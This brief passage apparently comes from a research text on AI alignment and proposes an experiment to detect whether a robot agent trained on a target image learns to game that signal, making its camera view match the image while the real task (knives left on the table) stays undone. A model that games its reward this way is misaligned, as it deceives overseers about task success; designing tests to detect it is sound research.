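To test directly whether the agent learns to match the target image without reaching the state it shows, researchers could put a movable camera or a print of the target within the robot's reach during training and record the true state with a separate sensor. If the agent had learnt only to match the image, the camera's view would grow closer to the target while the separate sensor showed the knives still on the table.
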